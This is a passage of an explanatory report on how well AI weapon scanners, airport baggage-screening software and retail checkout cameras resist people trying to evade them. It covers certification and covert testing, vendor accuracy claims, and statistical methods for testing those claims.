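Nobody in these cases needed to know how a neural network works. If a scanner misses some knives, an attacker can get one through by carrying it in and relying on the scanner's ordinary errors, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack." The ordinary miss rate is therefore the lowest success rate an attacker should expect, and choosing or hiding the weapon skillfully can only improve the attacker's chances. The public does not know the miss rate for any of the three products. Schools notice false alarms every day, but they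 learn of a miss only when someone uses the weapon or staff find it by other means.

Students also have an advantage over airline passengers because they pass the same scanner on about 180 school days a year. Without bringing a weapon, they can learn which harmless belongings set it off and how thoroughly staff respond. Frequent false alarms make this easier, because each one is another chance to watch a search. The process resembles the repeated queries of a black-box attack, although harmless items reveal less than a weapon would.

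The vendors' evidence would not have helped a school estimate these risks. According to the FTC, unfavourable findings had been removed from the main report Evolv used to promote its product. CurvePoint's laboratory figures appeared in a newspaper interview, without the number of trials or the guns used. Searches found no independent public test of any of the three products that gives both a detection rate for each type of weapon and the false alarm rate at the same setting. These rates, with details of the test behind them, would have given a school a much better basis for a decision than a promise to detect all weapons.

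## How airport screening equipment is certified, and what independent testers found

Airports have less need than schools to rely on a vendor's own figures, because official laboratories test security equipment before airports can install it. The public can find out that certain machines have passed, but the pass mark is secret, as is most of the information that would show whether the testers tried to evade detection.

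### From detection standard to airport in the United States

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening at about 440 US airports, starts by writing a detection standard for each kind of equipment. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process. The standards, which are classified, list the items the equipment must find, the lowest acceptable detection rate and the highest acceptable false alarm rate. For explosives, they also give the smallest quantity that must raise an alarm.

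A manufacturer's new machine or software then goes through three stages:

1. The Transportation Security Laboratory, a federal laboratory, tests it under controlled conditions against the detection requirements. TSA calls this stage certification.
2. TSA's own test facility checks other requirements, such as reliability and ease of maintenance.
3. TSA installs units at a few airports to see how well they work in realistic conditions, including how well they stand up to cyberattacks.

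Because a standard sets both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, a manufacturer can't pass by making a machine so sensitive that it flags too many harmless bags. For the standards GAO reviewed, TSA took two to seven years to get from an approved standard to equipment in airports. If updating a trained detector took nearly as long, attackers could exploit a known weakness for years.

TSA's standards take into account what attackers can build. When a new homemade explosive appears, government scientists concentrate on the mixtures that an adversary could realistically make. This threat model does not cover whether the attacker has studied the recognition software. Searches found no public TSA requirement that mentions adversarial examples, though the classified standards may cover them.

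Certification also applies only to the machine that the laboratory tested. In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, sent some explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners from airports back to the laboratory. Some no longer met the requirements, and one trace detector's detection rate was far below the required level. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance. Officers had been calibrating the equipment regularly, but calibration shows only that a machine is working and doesn't test whether it still meets the detection requirements.

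TSA now plans to review each technology every two to three years. The agency can't test with explosives at an airport, so it measures parts of the process, such as image quality. In February 2026, TSA told GAO that it had test plans for body scanners and CT scanners, but GAO had yet to assess the results and still listed its recommendation as partly addressed.

Image quality is a sensible check on a sensor, but a trained model can miss a knife even in a sharp image. Airports already have a tool for checking human operators, described in TSA's *49 CFR Part 1520*, a rule on sensitive information, which periodically shows them fictional threats. A similar tool could feed known threat images to recognition software and count the misses, although it would not test the scanner.

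### Europe's tests of software that looks for weapons

Under European rules, software that finds weapons and other banned items in baggage images is called automated prohibited items detection (APID). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) allows APID software to examine each image in place of an officer when an airport uses a scanner that checks for explosives automatically. An officer must still view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment.

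An officer still has to resolve every alarm, but may never see the image of a bag in which the software missed a knife.

The public text of the regulation requires only that this software be able to detect prohibited items and raise an alarm. There are three performance standards, but their details are in a separate decision that the Commission does not publish.

The public rules for explosives are more demanding. Detection must be "independent of the shape, position or orientation" of the material, which rules out a scanner that works only from favourable angles. The scanner must also raise an alarm if something in the bag prevents it from checking, so an attacker can't succeed just by blocking its view. These two rules are the closest the regulation comes to requiring robustness.

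The public text has no equivalent requirements for software that detects guns and knives, and it doesn't mention adversarial examples. Software has to recognise a knife by its shape, so requiring it to ignore shape would make no sense. It could sensibly be required to detect a knife in any position or orientation, and the unpublished decision may include that requirement.

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European governments, is responsible for testing. Test centres in different countries use common methods so that their results are comparable, according to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*. According to slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, a management group assigns each product to a test centre and later endorses the centre's report. ECAC gives its member governments information about performance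 but gives the public only a list of products that met a standard.

A product that passes is automatically eligible for the "EU Stamp", and EU airports can't install new APID software unless its stamp has been granted or is pending. TSA joined the process as an associated authority in June 2025.

ECAC's public list of APID software, updated on 28 July (ECAC, 2026), has entries for two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection. Both developers' software meets Standard 1. The entries identify the scanner, the software version and the trays used. They don't give the share of guns or knives that the software found, its false alarm rate, the number of bags tested or what Standard 1 requires.

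ECAC states on its own page that approval and certification are up to each country's aviation security authority, and that its evaluation is neither. The vendors still describe these results as certification. SeeTrue (2026) announced that it had received "formal ECAC certification", and the trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today also called its rival's result a certification, in Bielby's *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (2026).

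The difference is mostly legal, because laboratories do test the equipment. Both companies also had approval from the Netherlands before they appeared on ECAC's list. Smiths Detection (2024) reported that TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had tested its software for the national security authority. A buyer should still ask which authority approved the product and which version it approved.

The version matters because developers keep changing trained software. ECAC doesn't necessarily repeat the full test after a change. ECAC's letter *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* covers changes to a scanner that had passed full tests in earlier years. It says a German test centre reviewed evidence from the manufacturer. The July 2026 list records a change to the Smiths Detection entry that the management group accepted as "not-affecting detection".

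A document review may be enough for a new tray, but it would be much weaker evidence for a retrained model, which could keep the same average detection rate while missing knives at angles where the old model detected them. The public documents don't describe how ECAC handles retraining.

### The Secure 1000, tested by people who could practise

Even careful laboratory tests of equipment can give misleading results if they assume the wrong kind of attacker. One public example is the Rapiscan Secure 1000, a body scanner that US airports used from 2009 to 2013. It aimed weak X-rays at a person and used the rays that bounced back to form an image showing objects under clothing. An officer, rather than a neural network, identified objects in the image and decided whether to search the passenger.

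In *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (2014), Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues reported the first experimental study of a full-body scanner done independently of its manufacturer and customers. They bought the scanner on eBay from a seller who had found it at a surplus auction. It came from a US government facility in Europe, had never been used, and included manuals and detailed circuit diagrams. Because it was an older model than the ones at airports, they focused on weaknesses in the basic design.

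The testers first simulated an attacker who makes no attempt to evade the scanner. The operator could see the guns, knives and blocks of explosive they carried. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, had reached much the same result when it evaluated a prototype in 1991.

Mowery and colleagues then tested what an attacker could do if they knew how the machine worked and could practise on it. They checked the image after each attempt and adjusted their approach, using a dummy torso for all but the final scans. They got firearms, knives, simulated explosives and detonators past the scanner. They left some details out of the paper so that nobody could use it to copy the attacks, and they told Rapiscan and the Department of Homeland Security what they had found before publication. They suggested extra scans and the use of a metal detector, which would reduce the problem without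 eliminating it.

The Sandia result was correct for the attacker its testers had in mind, but treating it as evidence about attackers in general was a mistake. Mowery and colleagues blame the scanner designers' failure "to think adversarially", and they found the same failure in the public evaluations.

Practice mattered more than the testers had expected. Their first attempts at a new concealment method often showed up clearly in the image, even though they had the manuals and understood the physics. Other people had already worked out several of the same ideas from published information, without access to a machine, so secrecy about the design had not kept the ideas from attackers. However, an attacker without a scanner would have had trouble making the methods work reliably. Restricting access to scanners might therefore have helped more, but at least one other Secure 1000 was for sale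 on eBay for months.

This lesson applies directly to trained detectors, because somebody with a copy of the software can run the same cycle of trying and adjusting faster. An attacker with a body scanner has to set up each scan by hand, whereas a computer can test thousands of altered images overnight. Software also gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, whereas officers differ in what they notice. But real scans vary, so a trick that works on stored images may still fail at the checkpoint, as tests of X-Adv with small movements showed.

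Mowery and colleagues also attacked the scanner's computer. With physical access to the operator's console, they could replace its software and make the scanner hide weapons. They failed to take over the separate board that controlled the X-ray equipment, which they attribute to the board's simple design. Testing only the detection model would miss this danger, because an attacker who can replace a detector's software does not need an adversarial example.

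The study is weak evidence about how often an attack would succeed at an airport, because the researchers worked in a locked laboratory with no queue and no security staff. It also provides little evidence about the body scanners that US airports use now, which rely on millimetre waves instead of X-rays. Mowery and colleagues recommended independent adversarial tests of those scanners too. They did not reject TSA's claim that body scanners were the best available compromise.

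### Undercover tests at real checkpoints

By 2013, TSA had equipped its body scanners with software that marks suspicious areas on a generic outline of a body, so officers no longer had to interpret the images. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, an internal watchdog, then sent undercover testers through checkpoints to see how well the scanners, software and officers worked together.

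The public version of DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015) is a one-page summary that gives the purpose of the tests and mentions a single recommendation. The number of tests, the names of the airports and the results are secret.

Some of the results had already leaked in June 2015, when ABC News reported that testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* later referred to "extremely high failure rates" with the body scanners. Seventy attempts is a small sample, but if they were independent, the true detection rate was unlikely to be above about 12%. Nobody outside the government can tell whether ordinary smugglers would have done as well without knowing what the testers carried or how they hid it.

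Later summaries are just as short. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reports weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures, and makes eight recommendations. TSA accepted its findings. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reports the same three kinds of weakness for checked bags and makes three recommendations. The public can't tell from these documents whether screening improved between 2015 and 2022.

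A laboratory test and an undercover test answer different questions:

| | Laboratory certification | Undercover test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The equipment | Equipment, officers and procedures together |
| Setting | Controlled laboratory | Working checkpoint |
| Repetition | Many trials under the same conditions | Fewer trials under varying conditions |
| Main weakness | May not reflect use at an airport | Hard to tell what caused a failure |

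An undercover test that records only whether each weapon was caught can't show whether the equipment or the officers' searches need improvement. Suppose the equipment at one checkpoint flags 90% of hidden weapons and officers find 80% of those, while at another the equipment flags 75% and officers find 96% of those. Both checkpoints catch 72% of the weapons, but the first needs better searches and the second needs better equipment. Testers can identify the weaker step by also recording whether the machine raised an alarm each time.

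An undercover tester who carries a standard item in a standard way measures how the checkpoint copes with somebody who hasn't practised, not with an adaptive attacker. GAO's earlier *Aviation Security* report (April 2019) illustrates the difference by describing two TSA offices that ran undercover tests. One looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system and used intelligence about likely threats. The other checked whether officers followed the screening procedures.

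GAO analysed about 12,000 of the second office's tests from the 2017 financial year and compared tests by airport staff with the same tests by headquarters staff. It concluded that the office could not ensure that its results were reliable. An undercover test can easily go wrong, for example if officers recognise the tester.

TSA was also slow to act on what the first office found. Since 2015, that office had submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of them through this process, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide who should start work.

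### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

There are good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Attackers who knew the smallest amount of explosive that sets off an alarm could carry less, and those who knew which airports had done worst in undercover tests could go there. Someone with a copy of a detector could also use a published threshold to see exactly how far to lower a weapon's score, though they could probably work that out by experiment.

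Keeping test items secret also stops vendors from tailoring their systems to the test. A developer who knew which knives the laboratory uses could train a system on those knives, and it could pass without being able to recognise others. The classifier that Alcorn and colleagues trained on random poses had this weakness, since it still failed on most poses of objects it hadn't trained on.

The argument against secrecy is that buyers and the public have to take the result on trust. Mowery and colleagues note that evaluators who work for a manufacturer or its customers may have little incentive to find problems. Passengers could not have known that the public evaluations of the Secure 1000 had not considered an attacker who adapts. The authorities had released so little about the machine that outsiders could hardly debate whether it worked.

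Secrecy can keep a weakness from the people who are supposed to fix it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) describes an inspector general's report on undercover tests at US airports. The Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. The inspector general issued the final report in November 2025 and was still waiting for TSA's formal response in March 2026. The department's former head had told Congress that TSA had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general had received no evidence of this. IBTimes UK reported that spokespeople for the department and TSA called the inspector general's account misleading and said they had taken the recommended steps. Outsiders can't judge who is right because the finding is secret.

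The two sides of the argument are partly about different information. An attacker could use the test items, the thresholds and the methods that worked. A buyer mainly needs to know who did the testing, what kind of attacker they imagined, how well the product did overall and whether anyone fixed the problems. Several existing arrangements separate the two, at least in part:

- Cleared laboratories can examine the secret details and share them with governments, as ECAC's test centres do. ECAC then publishes the names of the products that passed.
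- GAO issued its report on undercover tests in a classified version with the results and a public version without them. The public version still revealed the unreliable data and the nine unresolved weaknesses.
- The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a general protocol for testing automated explosives detectors and left the detailed test plans to others. Outsiders can criticise such a method without seeing the test items.
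- Safe Skies, a non-profit organisation, evaluates security equipment at US airports so that individual airports can make informed decisions. Safe Skies' *Findings and Practices in Sharing Sensitive Information* (2017) describes its main work as perimeter and access control, not baggage screening.
- Vetted outsiders can receive protected details. TSA's *Sensitive Security Information* says that airports and others who hold such information may share it with vendors who need it for their work.

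An outside laboratory doesn't guarantee an independent check. TSA lets companies use outside testers in certain situations, but according to HSToday, the aim is to make the process more efficient and get equipment into airports faster. GAO's *TSA Acquisitions* found that TSA had no way to measure whether outside testing achieved this.

ECAC's testers don't work for the vendor, but its public list shows only which products passed. Similarly, the Evolv order requires the company to have good evidence for its claims but not to publish it.

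ECAC could publish a little more without helping an attacker. For each product on its list, it could state whether testers who knew the software and could practise on it had tried to defeat it, and how long they had. This would reveal no method of attack, and vendors of products listed as "not tested" would have a reason to ask for the test. National authorities could publish average detection and false alarm rates for broad groups of items, after a delay and without naming airports, though a low average might encourage an attacker.

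## Accuracy claims for checkout-free shops and self-checkout cameras

Airports can check whether a detector has passed an official test, but shops mostly have to rely on figures from the companies that sell the technology. In a checkout-free shop, cameras and sensors track what each customer takes, and the system charges for it automatically. At a self-checkout, customers scan their own goods while a camera checks for unscanned items. Amazon, which sells the best-known checkout-free system, claims high accuracy without giving a number, and some sellers of self-checkout cameras quote a fall in losses instead of an accuracy figure.

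### How Just Walk Out works out who took what

Amazon's Just Walk Out, launched in 2018, has to identify the product and the shopper. Customers usually present a payment card at the entrance, and the system links the card to a temporary code for that visit, according to Amazon (2024). The software adds a product to the shopper's virtual cart when their hand touches it on the shelf, and removes it if they put it back.

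Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* says the software uses overhead cameras, a 3D map of the shop, the product catalogue and, for items small enough to hide in a hand, weight sensors. Older versions processed a shopper's actions one after another, but since 2024 a single model has processed all the sensor data together. Amazon gives the example of a shopper who picks up and puts back several kinds of yogurt while another customer reaches for the same ones and the freezer door fogs up. The pots may be hidden from the cameras, but the shelf's sensors still register the change in weight. Amazon describes the new model as more accurate but doesn't say how accurate either version is.

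Weight sensors limit what a printed patch can achieve in a checkout-free shop, as they would at a till or in a cart. But the system can still identify a product correctly and charge the wrong person, an error that a test of product recognition alone would miss.

The equipment also varies between sites. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Just Walk Out just walks out new use cases* (2025) describes stadium shops where a lane of cameras outside the concession area replaces cameras throughout the shop. The lane is cheaper to build, but its cameras probably capture goods only as people carry them out, without clues from the shelf. An accuracy figure from a fully equipped shop may not apply to these shops.

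### What the reviewers in India did

In April 2024, Amazon announced it was removing Just Walk Out from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods grocery shops in the United States. News outlets soon ran headlines claiming that the technology had really been people in India watching shoppers on video.

The claim grew out of a May 2023 story in The Information, a technology news site. *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, also from The Information, explains that the original story was more modest than the later claim. It reported that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling images and videos to train the model and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged both kinds of work. Another figure in circulation was that people had been involved in 700 of every 1,000 visits in 2022.

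Amazon replied in a blog post that its staff label data and don't watch live video to produce receipts. Dilip Kumar, one of the technology's inventors, gave more detail in Del Rey's (2024) interview, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. Kumar said staff had labelled a large share of early visits to the bigger shops to train the algorithms, but not while the software was producing receipts. He said the figure of 700 in 1,000 "sounds high" and was wrong as a description of receipts. But people did check some visits before the customer got a receipt, when the software's confidence fell below a threshold. Kumar said this happened in a very small percentage of visits but declined to give the number. Entrepreneur reported that an Amazon spokesperson called it "a small minority" of visits.

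The two sides mostly disagree about quantity. Even if the 700 figure were right, it wouldn't mean that the software got 70% of visits wrong, because a person who labels a video for training may find that the software was correct. Amazon's answer is also incomplete, since "a small minority" could mean 1% or 20%, and a shop owner would want to know which. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* still repeated the stronger version of the story, stating that Amazon had admitted passing the work to remote cashiers. Amazon's own statements contradict this.

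Amazon has since decided to close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, saying it had not found the right economic model for expanding them. It still sells Just Walk Out to other businesses. In 2026, Amazon reported that the system was in use at more than 360 third-party locations in five countries and in break rooms at over 40 of its own warehouses. 365 Retail Markets (2026) announced another shop, at a technical college in Washington State, in September.

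### Accuracy with and without human correction

The argument over reviewers matters because an accuracy figure can include or exclude their corrections. Suppose the software alone gets 920 of 1,000 receipts right. It marks 100 visits as doubtful, including 60 of the 80 it got wrong. If reviewers correct all 60, 980 customers get a correct receipt. The vendor could truthfully advertise 92% accuracy for the software alone or 98% after review.

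The higher figure is the accuracy customers experience. The lower one, together with the share of visits that people review, shows how much the service depends on staff. A shop that buys a system because of the 98% figure could find it less accurate than expected if the vendor later cuts the number of reviewers.

The 20 errors that nobody reviewed, because the software's confidence was high, matter most for security. Honest shoppers cause many errors by blocking a camera or crowding round a shelf, which should tend to lower the software's confidence. An attacker looks for a trick that produces a wrong answer with high confidence, such as a successful altering patch. Reviewing low-confidence visits therefore protects much less against cheating than against accidents.

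Kumar said staff also check a small sample of videos to measure the system's accuracy, because it can't do this itself. A random sample would include some mistakes that the system made with high confidence. But if reviewers looked at one visit in a hundred, a thief could expect to use a trick about a hundred times before a reviewer saw it.

### From items to baskets

A figure such as 99% can also refer to items or to whole baskets. Checkout accuracy is the share of baskets in which every item and every count is right. If the system gets each item right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the checkout accuracy for a basket of *n* items is:

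$$\text{checkout accuracy} = p^{\,n}$$

If a system identifies each item with 99% accuracy and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-item bill is entirely correct is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%. A vendor could truthfully call this system 99% accurate even though nearly one in five customers buying 20 items would get a wrong bill.

| Items in basket | 99% accurate per item | 99.9% accurate per item |
|---|---|---|
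| 3 | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |

A crowded aisle or a badly placed camera can cause errors on several items at once, so real errors are not independent. For 20-item baskets at 99% accuracy per item, checkout accuracy (the share of baskets with no errors) must lie between 80% and 99%. It is 80% if every error falls in a different basket, and 99% if the errors are confined to 1% of baskets, in which every item is wrong. A vendor has to measure both per-item and checkout accuracy, because neither can be calculated from the other.

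Basket size greatly affects accuracy, so a result from a stadium kiosk is a poor guide to performance on a weekly grocery trip. Kumar said the move out of big grocery shops was partly because customers there want to see a running total, but small baskets also give the system fewer chances to make a mistake. RetailDetail reports that self-checkouts handle 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales in shops that have them, so the average self-checkout basket is worth about 40% less than one at a staffed till.

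Checkout accuracy is a good measure of how often honest customers get a wrong bill, but a poor measure of theft, because it counts an overcharge the same as an undercharge and a missed packet of chewing gum the same as a missed bottle of whisky. Thieves will choose the more expensive item, so a shop also needs the error rate for its expensive products, especially how often the system leaves them off the bill.

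### Everseen at Walmart

Self-checkout cameras have a narrower task than those in checkout-free shops, because the barcode scanner already identifies most products. The software compares the customer's actions on video with the till's record. If a customer appears to have bagged an item without scanning it, the software can show a message on the screen or alert staff.

Walmart used a system of this kind from the Irish company Everseen. Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue* reports that in 2020 a group of employees at Walmart's headquarters told the magazine Wired that the system didn't work well. One called it "a fake AI that just pretends to safeguard". The group sent a video of mock thefts, totalling $100, in which the system failed to alert staff when somebody passed two identical items through together. They also complained that it flagged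 harmless behaviour as shoplifting, which caused queues and, during the pandemic, brought staff into closer contact with customers.

Walmart replied that it assessed the technology regularly, had recently improved it and was confident that it met the company's standards. It said staff could ask customers to step back to address the health risk. In a statement to Fox Business, Everseen praised self-checkout as a way to reduce contact in busy shops, but did not address the missed thefts or the false alerts.

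The video can't show how often the system failed, because unhappy employees chose what to film. Walmart had results from many shops and could judge this much better, but it gave no detection rate or false alarm rate. Still, the employees had found a simple trick without any knowledge of the model, and that trick might barely affect a vendor's average accuracy over ordinary customers.

### Iceland's 80%

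Recent claims are more specific. In 2026, the British frozen food chain Iceland and its supplier SAI announced that SAI's system had helped to cut losses by 80% and false alerts by 50%. The system analyses video from a shop's existing cameras. It looks for missed scans and partial payment at the tills and for concealment in the aisles, then sends an alert to staff within eight seconds of confirming suspicious activity. The announcement, which The Retail Bulletin's *Iceland partners with SAI, leveraging its AI Visual Language Model* carried, leaves out four things that a reader would need in order to judge the 80% figure:

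- **The baseline.** It doesn't say how much the shops were losing before, or what other security they had.
- **Comparison shops.** It gives no figure for similar Iceland shops without the system over the same months.
- **The period.** "Since rollout" could mean a few weeks or more than a year.
- **The measure of loss.** Loss could mean all missing stock, theft alone, or only unscanned goods that the cameras detected.

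The missing comparison matters more because of which shops were chosen. The Grocer reports that about 200 of Iceland's 1,000-plus shops have the system, and Iceland's head of loss prevention credited SAI with a large part in improving the 100 worst. If Iceland picked shops after a terrible year, some would have improved anyway, since an unusually bad year often has a temporary cause, such as a local gang. A comparison with equally bad shops that didn't have the system would show how much of the improvement was due to the cameras.

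For security, the way Iceland measured loss matters most. If the software counts the thefts, it leaves out those by thieves who have learned to avoid detection, so losses appear to fall when the system gets worse. A stock count includes missing items whether or not a camera recorded the theft. Iceland could settle much of the question with its stock records. It puts the cost of theft at about £20 million a year, and its 100 worst shops account for about a third of its total stock losses. If theft follows the same pattern, an 80% cut in those shops alone would save more than £5 million a year.

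The 50% fall in false alerts is also hard to interpret without a starting figure and a detection rate, because a higher alert threshold alone could have produced it. The claim may still be true, and Iceland's plan to put the system into more shops suggests that it is satisfied. But the announcement would fall well short of the standard of evidence that the US order against Evolv sets for that company's advertising.

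Scandit, a scanning software company, launched a self-checkout camera product in September 2026 and said it recovers or deters more than 75% of self-checkout losses, according to Retail Times' *Scandit enters loss prevention market with Self-Checkout (SCO) solution* (2026). That figure combines recovered goods, which a shop can count, with deterred thefts, which it can only estimate by comparison with shops that lack the product. Amazon reports that shoppers stole less than 1% of inventory on average in Just Walk Out shops between June 2024 and May 2025, but only "when stores complied with operational requirements". Without knowing those requirements or how many shops failed to meet them, readers can't tell what the average was across all the shops.

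### Independent research on self-checkout losses

The best outside evidence is much less favorable to the cameras. A 2026 study of 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion found that technology for spotting missed scans reduced losses by 9%. Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, led the study. ECR Retail Loss, a retail industry group, commissioned it, so it is independent of the camera vendors but not of the shops.

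That doesn't directly refute the claims of 75% and 80%, because the percentages may refer to different totals. If missed scans made up a quarter of a shop's losses, a system that prevented 36% of them would cut total losses by 9%, and SAI's system also covers the aisles. Still, a buyer should take 9% as the more realistic starting point until a vendor produces a proper comparison.

The study also shows what these cameras have to find:

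| Type of loss | How often | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% of transactions | €2.50 |
| Wrong product chosen on screen | 0.18% to 0.2% of transactions | €1.50 |
| Customer leaves without paying | Much rarer | €88 |

Missed scans, unlike weapons in schools, are common enough for alerts to be useful. If a camera caught 90% of missed scans and raised a false alarm on 5% of other transactions, between 15% and 48% of its alerts would be correct. But one customer who leaves without paying costs as much as 35 missed scans, and *Convenience Store* reports that most technology for detecting missed scans is not designed to catch such customers. A system could therefore detect most missed scans and still fail to prevent a large part of the loss.

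Self-checkout seems to increase losses. The Grocer reports that losses were 33% higher in shops with the machines than in those without. This comparison is weak by itself, because retailers may install self-checkouts in busier shops that already lose more. Losses also rose by an average of 22% in the year after installation, which is better evidence because it compares shops with their own past.

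Nobody knows how much of this loss is deliberate. Retailers' estimates of the share due to theft ranged from 6% to 80%. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss said most of the loss comes from ordinary people making mistakes, but that range is too wide to support his statement. When an on-screen message prompted customers to check an item, they corrected themselves in more than 80% of cases. This is a good result for the shop, but it doesn't prove that the customers were honest, because a thief would also have good reason to scan the item after the prompt. The thief would also learn, without being penalised, what the camera can detect.

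TechSpot reports that in a survey of 340 retailers by Toast, which sells payment systems, 36% planned to invest in self-checkout in 2026, down seven percentage points from the year before. Self-checkout was the only technology in the survey to lose support. With samples of this size, chance alone could almost explain the drop. The survey is also weak evidence about cameras, because retailers may hold back for other reasons, such as already having enough machines.

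### Which figures include people trying to cheat

Several of these results presumably include data from real thieves, but that is different from a test in which someone tries to beat the system and records every attempt.

| Figure | People involved | Deliberate cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Just Walk Out: theft below 1% | Real shoppers | Probably some, but the number of attempts is unknown |
| Everseen: $100 of mock thefts | Walmart employees | Yes, but with no success rate |
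| Iceland and SAI: losses down 80% | Real shoppers | Probably some, but the number of attempts is unknown |
| Scandit: over 75% recovered or deterred | Not stated | Includes items skipped on purpose, but gives no separate rate |
| University of Leicester: losses down 9% | Real shoppers | Some, but retailers can't agree how much |

None of the company statements, news reports or research discussed here describes a formal adversarial test of a commercial checkout product. The Walmart employees are the only people known to have deliberately tried to fool one, and they produced a video rather than measurements. The closest published experiments are the patch tests on researchers' own checkout detectors and on two shopping apps. Amazon could run an adversarial test cheaply by paying people to steal from the mock shop in Seattle where it already tests upgrades to Just Walk Out.

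Such a test would need repeating. According to Convenience Store, some retailers expect shoppers to respond to the cameras by switching barcodes more often, hiding one product behind another or making payments fail. If these retailers are right, a loss figure from the first months after installation will include few losses from these tricks, and the system could do worse a year later even if its software hasn't changed.

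## How to test a vendor's accuracy claim against an attacker

No seller of checkout cameras is known to have published a formal adversarial test, and the results of airport tests are mostly secret. A buyer who wants to know how well a system works against people trying to beat it must therefore commission a test. The six-step procedure below would cost too much for a single school or shop, but a regulator, a courts service or a supermarket chain could run it once for hundreds of sites.

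The example throughout is an invented vendor that sells software for X-ray baggage scanners at courthouse doors. The vendor advertises that the software "detects 99% of weapons".

### Step 1: Restate the claim

Nobody can test the claim as it stands, because the vendor could explain away almost any result. If the software misses a knife, the vendor can reply that the knife was an unusual type, the scanner was an old model or the threshold was too high. The buyer should settle these points in writing before testing begins.

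| Part of the claim | Restated version |
|---|---|
| Items | Handguns and knives on the court's list of banned items, with a separate rate for each |
| Sensor | One named scanner model with a single view from above |
| Software | Version 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of the files |
| Threshold | 0.5, the setting the court will use |
| Viewpoint range | Any position in which the item can lie in a bag on the belt |
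| False alarm rate | At most 5% of ordinary visitors' bags, at the same threshold |
| Human role | Alarms from the software alone, before an officer looks at the image |

Separate detection rates for each weapon type prevent a vendor from hiding poor results for one type in a high overall rate. If a test uses 90 handguns and 10 knives, software that finds every handgun and nine knives has detected 99% of the weapons, even though it missed one knife in ten.

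As in undercover tests, the court should also record what the officer does with each alarm.

### Step 2: Decide how many trials to run

A trial here is one weapon in one bag going through the scanner. The calculation for X-Detect's harmless videos works for misses too. If the software misses nothing in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its miss rate *p*, at 95% confidence, comes from:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05$$

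A perfect score in 300 independent trials supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, which is enough to support the vendor's claim. A perfect score in only 30 trials supports a miss rate below about 10%.

Software that misses only one weapon in a thousand, a tenth of the rate the vendor claims, would still have a one in four chance of failing a test that requires a perfect score. A longer test that allows a few misses is more likely to pass good software without making it easier for bad software to pass. Passing any test listed below gives the same 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%.

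| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that software with a 0.1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The court has to choose a row before the test starts. If a tester sees one miss in 299 trials and then runs another 174, the software gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A vendor may offer a smaller test in which the software found 99 out of 100 weapons. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval for the miss rate from 0.03% to about 5.4%, so the result is compatible with missing one weapon in 18. This two-sided interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, whereas the 300-trial calculation puts the whole 5% at the upper end. With the two-sided method, a perfect score in 300 trials gives an upper limit of 1.2%. Either method is acceptable, but a buyer comparing two products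 should use the same one for both.

All these figures assume independent trials, and this is where tests most often go wrong. Suppose the vendor scans ten knives 100 times each. As with X-Detect's repeated videos of 20 products, the 1,000 scans contain much less information than scans of 1,000 different knives would. Statisticians estimate how much less with this formula:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

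Here *n* is the total number of scans, *m* is the number of scans of each item, and *n*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of independent trials that would give the same amount of information. The correlation ρ measures how closely the results for one item agree. It is 0 if scans of the same knife agree no more than scans of different knives, and 1 if every scan of a knife gives the same result. The next table uses a correlation of 0.2 and assumes no misses.

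| Test | Scans | Worth, in independent trials | Miss rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 100 scans each | 1,000 | 48 | 6.0% |
| 50 items, 20 scans each | 1,000 | 208 | 1.4% |
| 100 items, 10 scans each | 1,000 | 357 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 items, 1 scan each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

With ten items and this correlation, no number of scans can give more information than 50 independent trials, so buying more knives is much better value than running more scans. A test with no misses can't show whether misses cluster, so the tester has to take the correlation from earlier tests or make a cautious guess. Misses can also cluster if every item travels in the same few bags or one person does all the packing.

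The false alarm rate needs its own sample, ideally of bags that real visitors bring. If the software flags 50 of 1,000 harmless bags, the true rate is probably between 3.7% and 6.5%, so even this fairly large sample can't confirm that the software meets a 5% limit.

### Step 3: Report every viewpoint bin

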